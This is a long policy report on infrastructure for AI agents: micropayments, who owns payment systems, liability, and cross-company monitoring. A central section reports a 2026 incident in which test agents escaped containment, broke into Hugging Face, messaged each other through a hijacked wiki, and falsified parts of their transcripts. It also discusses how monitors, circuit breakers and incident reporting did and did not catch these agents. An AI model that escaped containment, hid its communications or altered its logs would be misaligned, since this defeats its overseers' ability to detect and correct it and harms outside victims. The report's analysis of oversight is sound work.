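| US instant bank transfer, at the 4.5 cents banks pay | 4.5 cents (14%) | 4.5 cents |
| Pix, at an early estimate of 0.22% for shops | 0.07 cents (0.2%) | $1.98 (0.2%) |
| x402 on the Base blockchain, average network fee | 0.26 cents (0.8%) | 0.26 cents |

At 32 cents the seller would keep one cent, and below 31 cents it would lose money on every sale, so 황 is right in substance. But sellers of cheap data have long been able to avoid this problem by selling credit in advance or sending one bill for many purchases. A hundred lookups on a single $32 card charge would cost $1.23 in fees, or 3.8%. Bundling works badly only when the agent wants one lookup from a seller it may never visit again, and x402 is most useful in that case.

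The comparison is also unfair to cards because their fees help pay for fraud checks and refunds. The Pix row suggests that tiny payments do not need a blockchain, since Brazil's central bank charges banks one centavo for every ten transfers. However, a commercial bank may set its own minimum fee for a shop.

#### Whether the 75 million is real

The monthly figure is almost certainly wrong. Merit Systems' *x402* (2026) reports 191.5 million payments from the protocol's start to 11 July 2026, so 75 million in a month would have been two-fifths of the total. Hodge's count, on three blockchains, had reached only 198.9 million by early September. The website was probably still showing an old snapshot. An article carried by MEXC, another cryptocurrency exchange, reports that Coinbase gave the same figures, 75 million and $24 million, in December 2025.

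The average of 32 cents is better supported. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million on Base over 280 days, also an average of 32 cents. But a few large payments pull that average up. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), which uses a wider definition, put the median payment on Base in August at 0.6 cents.

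A harder problem is that many buyers and sellers are the same people. Payment counts are easy to inflate because facilitators cover the network fee and nothing on a blockchain shows who controls an account. Ling and colleagues therefore traced the money through the accounts around each sale. In one case, somebody spread $10,000 over 337 accounts in amounts of $40 or $50. Those accounts made 31.6 million payments to a single hub, which sent 98% of the money back to the original funder.

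They classed 21% of payments as fictitious, meaning that an account paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked accounts, though some of these may be internal bookkeeping by companies that run wallets for their customers. Only 15% reached anyone outside such a group. At most $20.3 million of the payments by value could be independent trade. Of the money that went outside a linked group, only $188,000 demonstrably went to services in the main public catalogue, and even those buyers and sellers may have been connected.

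Even those payments may not have come from AI agents, since an ordinary script leaves the same record. Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which eliminated about half the value. Of the remaining $25.6 million, between 0.6% and 7.5% (roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over sixteen months) looked like the work of agents. This range may be too low, because the test assumed that a buyer that always pays the same price is a script, and many agents probably do that too.

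Some evidence points to a healthier underlying market. Four Pillars, a research firm, cites an estimate that the artificial share of payments fell from around 90% early on to between 20% and 30%, while the total also fell. Bitquery found that 97% of the 95 sellers on Base with at least a thousand payments in July were still trading in August, but the typical seller took in $2.50 that month.

Agents already spend far more on ordinary shopping. Meta says that shopping is the most common use of its Muse agent and that purchases average more than $200 (Birch 2026, *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*). A card's fixed fee hardly matters on a purchase of that size, so existing payment systems will probably handle most agent spending for some time.

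### Who owns the systems that already move money

These existing systems have tried public, private and consortium ownership, sometimes in the same country.

| System | Who owns and runs it | Payments in 2024 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pix, Brazil | The central bank | 64 billion | Free for individuals, a small fee for businesses |
| UPI, India | NPCI, a non-profit company that banks own and the central bank supervises | 172 billion | Free for shops on most payments |
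| RTP, United States | The Clearing House, which large banks own | 343 million | 4.5 cents, charged to the sending bank |
| FedNow, United States | The Federal Reserve | 1.5 million | 4.5 cents, charged to the sending bank |
| Visa, worldwide | Shareholders | 234 billion | A little over 2% on a typical American credit card |

Central banks run both Pix and FedNow, yet Pix carried more than 40,000 times as many payments. FedNow had opened only in July 2023, but Pix handled over nine billion payments in its first full year. Brazil's rules explain the gap better than age does. Brazil required every institution with more than 500,000 customer accounts to join, and required a free service for individuals. American banks could choose whether to join FedNow, many joined only to receive money, and their customers already had cards that paid them rewards. The power to make banks take part seems to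 have mattered more than who owned the payment system.

A central bank with that power also regulates its own competitors. In June 2020, five months before Pix opened, Brazil's central bank suspended a payment service that WhatsApp had launched days earlier. It said it wanted to protect competition and the payment system, and it allowed the service to resume the following year. The suspension may have been justified, but a private rival could hardly regard the central bank as neutral.

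Public ownership did not make every part of the system secure, either. C&M Software is a private company that connects smaller institutions to the central bank's systems. In July 2025, thieves used an employee's login there to steal more than R$540 million (about $100 million) from institutions' reserves, not from customers' accounts. The central bank later capped transfers at R$15,000 for unlicensed institutions that connect through such contractors, and for any institution whose contractor it had not approved.

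In India, banks own the central payment system, the regulator can overrule them, and private apps deal with the public. Two of those apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, handle more than four-fifths of payments, and the system's operator, NPCI, has repeatedly postponed a rule that would limit any app to 30%. Shops have paid nothing on most transactions since 2020, so the government subsidises the banks. It set aside ₹15 billion (about $175 million) for small merchants' payments for 2024–25. If agents start making thousands of tiny payments a day on a free system, taxpayers or banks will have to cover the processing costs.

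The United States has two instant payment systems partly because small banks did not want to depend on the one run by The Clearing House, which their largest competitors owned. They lobbied the Federal Reserve to build an alternative, FedNow. FedNow is small, but a bank that dislikes The Clearing House's terms can use it instead. A public registry of agents could be valuable for the same reason, even if few people used it.

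A consortium can become a publicly traded company, as Visa and Mastercard did. Visa grew out of a card that Bank of America launched in 1958 and licensed to other banks. In 1970 the licensees took over the programme through a company they owned together. Mastercard began in 1966 as a rival association of banks. Joint ownership got competing banks to accept each other's cards, but merchants then sued the banks for setting fees together. Mastercard sold shares to the public in 2006 and Visa in 2008. Complaints about market power continued after the change of owners, and in 2024 the Justice Department sued Visa, accusing it of monopolising debit payments.

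#### What each has done about agents

The card networks have moved fastest. Visa and Mastercard both announced agent programmes in April 2025. Birch reports that by July 2026 agents were making live purchases through Visa in Europe, with more than 30 card issuers and merchants taking part, and that Mastercard had enabled all its European issuers. Mastercard allows only registered agents to pay and replaces the card number with a token.

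This gives Mastercard something like the power that browser makers have over websites. A bank or shop that wants to keep taking its cards has to follow its rules in every country where it operates. The networks used such power in 2015, when they made American shops that could not read chip cards responsible for certain kinds of fraud, and chip readers soon spread. They could make shops that accept unregistered agents responsible for fraud in the same way, without waiting for legislation. However, the registration only works for cards. Birch, who welcomes the programmes, points out that they do not give a merchant portable, legally recognised proof of whom an agent acts for.

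In October 2025, NPCI began a pilot with OpenAI and the payments company Razorpay that let people shop in ChatGPT and pay through UPI. It relied on features that suit agents well, which let a customer reserve a sum for later purchases from one merchant or allow someone else to spend up to a monthly limit. In June 2025, Brazil added to Pix recurring payments that a customer approves once, and start-ups there offer AI assistants that send Pix payments on request over WhatsApp. Neither the Federal Reserve nor The Clearing House was on the x402 Foundation's list of founding members.

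### Payment as a point of control

An agent can copy itself or change its identifier, but it generally needs money to rent computers or hire people. Hadfield and colleagues therefore propose that banks and payment companies require agents to pass checks before they transact, restrict the kinds of payment agents can make, and agree on how to freeze accounts linked to rogue agents. The aim is to stop an agent from amassing wealth faster than regulators can respond.

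They also acknowledge the main objection, which is that strict limits might push agents into cryptocurrency, which anyone can use without showing identification and where payments are hard to reverse. They suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency, or at least unregulated kinds, unless a person approves. This would help with an agent that goes wrong by accident, but it would do little against a criminal, who can take a model with downloadable weights and train the refusal out.

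The danger is smaller with the cryptocurrency that agents use now. Circle can freeze USDC at any address and has done so at the authorities' request, so a private company central to x402 can block an account much as a bank can. A rogue agent could switch to a coin with no issuer, such as bitcoin, but few sellers on x402 accept it. A government that wants to keep the power to freeze funds has reason to regulate stablecoins rather than ban them, because a ban would leave only the coins it can't freeze.

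Existing controls are also poorly suited to payments by agents. Hodge observes that these payments are individually too small to reach nearly any limit on value, but numerous enough to exceed nearly every limit on number. A bank's software might flag one transfer of €36,000 but allow forty of €900, or it might block a legitimate agent for buying 5,000 data records in an afternoon.

The cheapest protection is a separate account for the agent, which requires no new protocol or law. If the workshop puts €1,000 in that account, the attack that ordered forty gearboxes runs out of money at the second one. 황 describes an open-source wallet that also sorts payments by size. Small payments go through at once, larger ones trigger a notice or a delay, and the largest need the owner's approval. Such tiers also need a running total, because otherwise an agent could spend a large sum through many small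 payments.

#### Who pays when an agent buys wrongly

Suppose the agent buys a gearbox within budget and without any fraud, but the shaft is 2 mm too wide. Under AP2, who is responsible may depend on the mandate the manager signed. If it specified the diameter, the supplier should have refused the order. If it specified only "a gearbox under €900", the record proves that the manager authorised the purchase, and the workshop would have to rely on the supplier's returns policy. Signed mandates therefore protect sellers from buyers who change their minds, as well as protecting buyers from hijacked agents.

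Consumers have more rights than the workshop does, but those rights mostly cover payments they did not authorise. The American law on electronic transfers generally does not protect customers against payments made by a person to whom they gave the means of access, until they tell the bank to stop them. Whether software counts as a person here is unsettled. If it does, someone who gives an agent their bank login could lose the protection they would have had if the login had been stolen.

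Speed makes the problem worse. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* acknowledges that the card industry's time limits and rules of evidence assume one clear order placed at human speed, and that there is no settled way to reverse payments that pass through chains of agents. Crypto-based systems can also add protection. Bitquery found a checkout service on Base that holds money in escrow and can refund it, for which the main operator charges 1% or slightly more. Refunds were rare, with 70 among about 168,000 completed payments in August.

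Contracts will probably assign liability for agents' payments before legislation does, and their terms will favor the party that writes them. Card networks can set liability in their rulebooks, and an agent's provider can disclaim it in terms of service. A legislature could set a simple default, for example that the provider bears the loss when its agent exceeds a written limit and the principal bears it otherwise. That would give providers a reason to enforce limits and principals a reason to write them carefully.

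#### Where the law stands in the way

Some countries wrote their laws on the assumption that only the account holder would pay. South Korea restricts people from lending or delegating their "access media", such as cards and passwords, and requires financial transactions to be in a person's real name. 황 explains that letting an agent pay could therefore count as illegally giving one's credentials to someone else. In May 2026 the Korea Institute of Finance concluded that these rules made direct transactions by AI largely impractical. In its revised guidelines in June, the financial regulator anticipated agents that handle everything from recommendation to payment, but chose to test them first in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with temporary exemptions.

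The sandbox is a sensible compromise because the old ban on lending out accounts hinders money launderers, who often pay to use other people's. A narrow exception for agents with a registered principal and a spending cap would preserve most of that benefit. European law poses a milder version of the problem because it generally requires two proofs of identity when a customer starts an online payment. A manager who approves limits in advance might satisfy that rule, but lawmakers did not write it with shopping agents in mind.

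### Europe and the digital euro

Mastercard's rule about registered agents would apply in Europe as well as the United States, and many European officials dislike that kind of dependence. International networks, chiefly Visa and Mastercard, handle about two-thirds of card payments in the euro area, according to the European Central Bank (ECB), and thirteen euro countries have no card network of their own. Officials worry about the cost and about Europeans being cut off in a political dispute. With agents, they also have to worry that two American companies could end up deciding which agents may shop in Europe.

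The ECB is preparing a digital euro, electronic cash that it would issue and people would hold through their banks or a public provider. Basic use would be free for individuals. Shops would have to accept it, and their fees would be capped. In October 2025 the ECB said it could start a pilot in 2027 and issue the currency in 2029 if legislators passed the necessary law in 2026.

One way the digital euro would suit agents is through conditional payments, which go through when an agreed event occurs. The ECB has tested these, though it has ruled out money that can be spent only on certain things. The workshop's €790 could sit in reserve until the carrier confirmed delivery. Many banks oppose the project because customers may move deposits out of their accounts. The ECB plans to limit holdings for that reason, and the figure mentioned most often is €3,000 per person. Businesses could accept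 digital euros but not keep a balance, so the workshop would have to fund each purchase from its bank account.

Wero, owned by a consortium of several large European banks, is a quicker alternative. People have used it to send money between bank accounts since 2024, and online shops have begun to accept it. It avoids the American networks and needs no new legislation, but it operates in only a few countries, and its owners have little reason to undercut the card fees they also earn. The digital euro would reach the whole currency area by law, as Pix reached all of Brazil's large banks. By 2029, though, Europeans' agents may have spent four years paying by card, and shops will have built their checkouts around the card networks' rules. The ECB could reduce that risk now by publishing how an agent would prove its authority to spend digital euros, so that the FIDO Alliance's standard can support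 them from the start.

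## Monitoring: who watches agents across companies

If the workshop's agent starts ordering gearboxes that nobody needs, the bank may freeze the account and the AI developer may stop the agent. Both have reason to monitor the agent, since the bank could have to refund the money and the developer could lose a customer. Neither gains much from finding out whether the same fault is emptying accounts at another bank, because most of the benefit would go to strangers, as with the incident database described earlier.

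Companies and governments have three main tools for watching across companies.

| Tool | What it does | Data it needs | Useful speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared monitoring | Compares signs of trouble from several companies to find a common cause | Server addresses, account names, agent identifiers and times, in a common format | Hours |
| Incident reporting | Tells an authority what went wrong and what the company did about it | An account of the cause, the damage and the fix | Days or weeks |
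| Circuit breaker | Pauses activity automatically when a measure passes a limit | One reliable live measure, and a record of who can stop what | Seconds or minutes |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns that a duty to report incidents does not give anyone the capacity to respond to them.

### The breach of Hugging Face

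In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It had switched off some safeguards and meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass the test. OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give this sequence:

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
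| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet and leave each other messages | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security tool flags odd activity during a test, and on-call staff decide the test can continue | OpenAI's responders |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal system | OpenAI's security leaders, and the software's maker a day later |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests | OpenAI |
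| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face over a weekend | Hugging Face, within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | The public, but not whose agents did it |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare records and find a match | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

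Hugging Face noticed the attack with its own AI-assisted monitoring, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement. According to The Decoder, the company had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face nine days after it began, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in someone else's account on an outside service. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those credentials, and its investigation had found both that account and the name of an OpenAI server, so each company held part of the evidence. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data.

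The alerts that OpenAI investigated on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came from problems inside its own systems. According to OpenAI, the agents' attacks on its network set off the last alert but played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's network, the company might have taken much longer to learn what they had done to Hugging Face.

Better monitoring inside OpenAI would probably have helped most. The company had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the investigation to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour.

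OpenAI has also changed its rule for the most severe alerts. Staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff let the test keep running because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule would have required them to justify continuing. It works somewhat like a circuit breaker, but it still depends on people and covers only one company.

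Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six unpaid days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. Their investigation did not cover how OpenAI detected and investigated the breach, so OpenAI is the only source for most of the dates before 16 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted anything important it removed.

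The investigators also admit that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of their decisions while drafting and editing. Investigators with a legal right of entry, like those who examine plane crashes, would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

### What a shared monitor would have changed

Even if AI developers, cloud companies and large websites had all been sending signs of trouble to a shared monitoring body, before the break-in the body would have known only what OpenAI told it. The events of late May and 5 July were both worth reporting, and an outsider might have asked whether the agents had reached anyone else's systems. But the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the agents' message board, so their report would probably have described an outage and a software flaw.

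The body could have done little during the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. Its best chance to help would have come afterwards. If Hugging Face had sent the server name and the outside account to every large AI developer as soon as it found them, OpenAI could have searched its records and perhaps found the match several days earlier. The 16 July announcement didn't have this effect because it described the attack without those details.

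Those days would have mainly helped OpenAI and bystanders. Hugging Face had already contained the attack, but agents kept attacking OpenAI's network until 19 July. They had also used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, according to a July update from OpenAI (2026), and the body could have helped warn those services.

It could also have vetted defenders in advance. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model on its own machines. OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models only after the two companies had connected the incidents.

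The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, found that work on identifying agents is further along than work on detecting and remedying the harm they do. The breach illustrates why detection and remedy deserve more attention, since a registry of agents would not have stopped it.

### Precedents from finance and software

#### Trading halts

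On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6%, partly because automated selling lowered prices, which triggered more automated selling. A year later regulators approved rules under which all the exchanges would stop trading after a large enough fall. The exchanges still operate these halts, under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves.

US stock exchanges first used their circuit breakers on 27 October 1997, by which time the thresholds were badly out of date. The original rule stopped trading after a fall of 250 points, about 12% of the index in 1988. The exchanges had since raised the limit to 350 points, but shares had risen so much that this was less than 5%. They soon switched to percentages. A limit on the number of orders agents may place would become outdated much faster, because agent traffic can multiply within a year.

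A 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops US stock trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020. Shares fell further after some of the halts, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without them, but trading resumed each time. A similar rule in China worked less well in January 2016. Investors apparently rushed to sell before a halt could trap them, and regulators dropped the rule after four trading days.

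A general halt for agents would be much harder to design than a halt in share trading, which has an index that everyone accepts and a limited number of exchanges that can stop it. Agents act on millions of websites, and no single number measures whether they are behaving badly. Stopping them all would also leave well-behaved agents' tasks unfinished.

Narrower pauses are a better model. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American shares plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour without triggering the market-wide halt. An automatic five-second pause in one futures contract helped end the fall, and exchanges later added short pauses for individual shares. An AI developer could pause every agent that uses a particular supplier's catalogue when many of them suddenly start placing repeat orders. The forty gearbox suppliers would then need only one company to notice the pattern.

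#### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

The public model has a precedent in the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created in 2010 after the financial crisis. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and its members include the heads of agencies that each supervise part of the financial system. A research office attached to the Treasury can demand data from financial companies. The council can also put a large nonbank company under Federal Reserve supervision if its failure could endanger the whole system.

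The council used this power on the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife and the lender GE Capital. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a judge overturned the council's decision, partly because the council had not considered what supervision would cost the company. GE Capital got off the list by selling most of its business, so the power had some effect. By October 2018 none of the four was still on the list.

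A council for agents could bring together consumer, banking and cybersecurity officials, who now see different parts of the problem. It would be suited to dangers that develop slowly, such as thousands of businesses coming to depend on one model. But a committee of agency heads would be little help on a weekend like that of 11 July, and courts might reject its decisions unless Congress clearly defined its powers.

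#### The Consolidated Audit Trail

After the flash crash, American officials took nearly five months to publish a full explanation, because no one had a complete record of trading across exchanges. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build one. As a consortium, they built and now run the Consolidated Audit Trail, which records orders, changes to orders, and trades in American shares and options.

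It took twelve years to complete. The exchanges replaced their first contractor in 2019 after delays, and brokers began reporting only in 2020. In 2016 the SEC expected the central system to cost at most about $55 million a year to run, but the 2024 budget was close to $250 million.

In 2023 the SEC approved a plan that split the costs between exchanges and brokers but let the exchanges pass their share on to the brokers. A brokers' association and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued. In July 2025 an appeals court threw out the plan, finding that the SEC had not justified this arrangement and had relied on an outdated economic analysis.

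The database lets investigators see what they couldn't before, but most of the data arrives the next morning, so it helps them explain a crash, not stop one. An equivalent for agents would be more expensive and less informative, because agents' actions vary widely while share orders all contain much the same information. One agent might buy a gearbox and another might rewrite a company's software. Anyone planning a complete record of agents' actions should settle what it is for and who will pay for it before ordering companies to build it.

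#### The CVE list

The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list is a much cheaper approach. Since 1999 it has given each publicly known software flaw a number, so that software makers, customers and security firms know they are discussing the same one. Hundreds of companies and other bodies assign the numbers, and MITRE, a non-profit, runs the programme with US government funding.

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE list of software vulnerabilities would expire the next day. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, extended the contract at the last moment for eleven months. Members of the programme's board announced a non-profit foundation that could take it over with money from several sources, and the European Union opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025. The CVE list was still in use after the extension ended. OpenAI reports that one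 of the flaws its agents exploited in July 2026 later received a CVE number.

Agent incidents need a similar system. When OpenAI began investigating its agents on 19 July, it did not yet know that they had caused the breach Hugging Face was investigating. A shared incident number, with a short list of technical clues that only vetted investigators could see, would cost far less than a complete record of what agents do. The close call in 2025 is a reason to have several funders from the start, even if one government provides most of the funding.

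### What companies already have to report

California, New York and Illinois require leading AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the breach probably fell outside their laws. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the three laws use the same four categories of incident. Three of the categories require actual harm, such as injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

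A California official confirmed in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily and has since asked the state for a tougher law (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Arnold and Llerena criticise the existing threshold because officials often need a report to find out whether an incident involved deception or greater risk. They propose that companies report unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, even when nobody was harmed.

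European law is broader. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed gives signatories five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

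The EU AI Act's reporting duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, but the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Developers usually test their most capable models before releasing them, so this gap includes some of the incidents regulators most need to know about.

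OpenAI has filed a European report about a different incident. Its agents had used a dormant German wiki for about two months to message each other. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 of their posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, the day after the researchers published. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

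The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission will not say when OpenAI filed the report. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so neither of the code's deadlines clearly applied. An early report might still have been useful, because the agents passed messages through an unapproved channel, which was also one of the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach.

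Public incident lists don't fill this gap. The OECD's entry for the breach, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI announced its role. A list that relies on public news can help researchers count incidents, but it can't warn the next victim about an incident that a company has kept quiet.

### Current proposals

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. It would give NIST a year to write standards for finding, checking and controlling the agents on an organisation's network. The standards would cover a continuously updated inventory of agents and tamper-proof logs of their actions. They would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies seeking new federal contracts to meet them, according to *New bill cracks down on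 AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026).

The bill's voluntary standard falls well short of Gottheimer's claim to reporters that it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country" (quoted in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026)). The bill would mostly help organisations watch their own networks, which they already have reason to do. Several of its corporate supporters, including Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

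Tamper-proof logs may be the most useful part of monitoring. Wijk and colleagues examined agent transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them by making it look as if they had run a different command. An investigator needs a record that the agent cannot alter, kept on a system the agent cannot reach.

A separate House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. This would give officials the power to intervene that the Stop Rogue AI Act mostly lacks, but they would still need to learn of the danger in time.

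Hadfield and colleagues propose model deployment cards, which would need no legislation. Under one version, a company would publish a card after each financial quarter, covering both outside use, such as misuse and attempts to get round safeguards, and the company's own use, including attempts by agents to escape or collude. Some figures would go only to auditors or regulators. Hadfield and colleagues hope that one company's card would put pressure on others to follow, but the cards are still only a proposal.

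A quarterly card would be better for tracking trends than for warning of emergencies. The agents' activity in late May would have gone in the card for the quarter ending 30 June, and the break-in began eleven days after that quarter ended. OpenAI would have had to publish the card unusually fast for anyone to act on it. Compiling the card might still have helped inside the company, because it would have meant asking each team about escape attempts, including the team that had seen some.

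Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about flaws, threats and worrying abilities in their most advanced models. Six companies took part in the pilot: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have already exchanged security flaws and collections of prompts that defeat safeguards.

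Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this works. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of its use unclear, and the Forum has since published more about its rules than its results. The agreement covers models' ability to act autonomously, so OpenAI could have shared what its staff saw in May, but it was not required to. Hugging Face was not a member of the pilot. The Forum plans to include other AI developers and to explore sharing with governments. It should also add the websites and cloud companies that agents are likely to attack.

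The Forum opposes broad reporting duties. It argues that vague rules would bury serious incidents under trivial ones, and that companies should report near misses through voluntary channels. The first point is sound, but voluntary channels work poorly when a near miss would embarrass the company that saw it. A law could require a two-line notice of any unexplained escape from a test environment, and a full report only if officials asked for one. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar two-stage approach for cases where a detailed report would distract staff from containing an incident.

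### Trade secrets, privacy and a target for attackers

AI developers worry that reports will expose valuable information to rivals. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues quote only thirty passages of its models' raw reasoning, and removed some figures to protect its intellectual property. The researchers still published a detailed account, so outside scrutiny can work even when some information is kept secret. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and requires officials to weigh trade secrets before passing reports on, according to the text at Counsel Stack. But secrecy can go too far. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, even with people who could act on it.

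Privacy is a harder problem because agents' logs contain details of their principals' business. A monitoring body that collected every order would learn who supplies the workshop and what it pays. But checking for known attacks requires much less data. The body could send each company a list of suspicious accounts and server names, and the company could search its own logs and report only the matches. This method would have been enough to connect OpenAI with the Hugging Face breach.

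Detecting an unknown attack, such as an agent placing forty unwanted gearbox orders with forty suppliers, requires someone to see that the orders came from the same agent. An agent registry could count how often suppliers check each identifier, without collecting data on what they sell, and warn the principal if the count suddenly jumps. The Consolidated Audit Trail has similarly reduced the personal data it requires. The SEC stopped requiring Social Security numbers in 2020, and in February 2025 it let brokers leave out customers' names, addresses and birth years. Investigators can still follow suspicious trades and then ask the broker to identify the customer.

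A central store of logs would also be an attractive target, especially if it described flaws companies hadn't fixed yet. Leaving logs with the companies that made them and deleting shared clues after a set period would reduce the danger. Hugging Face saw an advantage in analysing the attack on its own machines, because this kept stolen credentials from leaving them.

A shared circuit breaker would give attackers another target, since someone who could send false alarms might shut down a competitor's agents. Signing alerts and requiring a second company to confirm them before any long pause would make this harder, and a quick way to lift mistaken pauses would limit the harm. Waiting for confirmation would slow the response a little, so a short pause could start on the first alert.

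Even a secure and private reporting system will fail if companies fear that honest reports will be used against them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine safety-critical industries and considers, among other choices, whether a regulator should run the reporting system. In American aviation, part of the job belongs to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots and has collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days. An AI reporting system could offer similar protection for prompt reports of near misses, while leaving victims free to sue over real damage.

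## Oversight, security and accountability under each model

Any registry, payment network or monitoring body will fail at some point, whoever owns it. Other shared systems have already failed under public, private and consortium ownership, so there is a record of what went wrong, how much outsiders could find out and who covered the losses.

### Security

| Failure | Who ran the system | Scale | Cause | Time to recover |
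|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | A company | 8.5 million Windows computers | A faulty update | About ten days until 99% were back |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS), October 2025 | A company | Customers of its northern Virginia data centres, and some elsewhere | A timing fault that erased an address | 14½ hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A company | Sites across a network that serves about a fifth of the web | A file that doubled in size | Three hours for most traffic, nearly six for everything |
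| US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), 2014–15 | A government agency | Records of 22.1 million people | A contractor's stolen login and weak sign-in checks | Eleven months to find the intruders, and the data never came back |
| Estonian ID cards, 2017 | A government | About 760,000 cards | A flaw in a private manufacturer's chip | Two months to block the weak cards, and five more for owners to renew them |
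| US air traffic network, November 2026 | A government agency and its contractor | 17 of 22 long-distance control centres | Overloaded routers | Under five hours |

CrowdStrike, which sells security software to large organisations, released an update that crashed customers' computers. According to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one part of the program was written to read 21 pieces of data but another supplied only 20, so computers crashed when the program tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike had not released the update in stages, which would have limited the damage. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, going by the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, but many of the crashed computers had to be repaired by hand. The crash affected less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers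 through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but the effects were felt worldwide because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks and hospitals.

AWS, which rents out computing power, was running copies of the same program to update the address of a database that many other services use. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a slow copy replaced the current address record with an outdated one, and a faster copy then deleted that record because it was old, leaving the database with no address. Engineers restored the database in under three hours, but the services that depended on it had built up such a backlog that full recovery took almost twelve more hours.

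The Cloudflare outage began in a system that websites use to recognise bots. Cloudflare (2025) traced it to a change in database permissions, which duplicated entries in a file that its network uses to score visitors. The file exceeded a limit of 200 entries, which crashed the software that passes traffic to websites. An older version of the software kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so sites that block bots also blocked people.

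Suppliers that rely on an agent registry would need to decide in advance what to do when it crashes. Refusing every agent they can't check stops trade, but accepting every agent gives thieves a reason to crash the registry. A reasonable compromise is to accept small orders from agents they already know and hold the rest.

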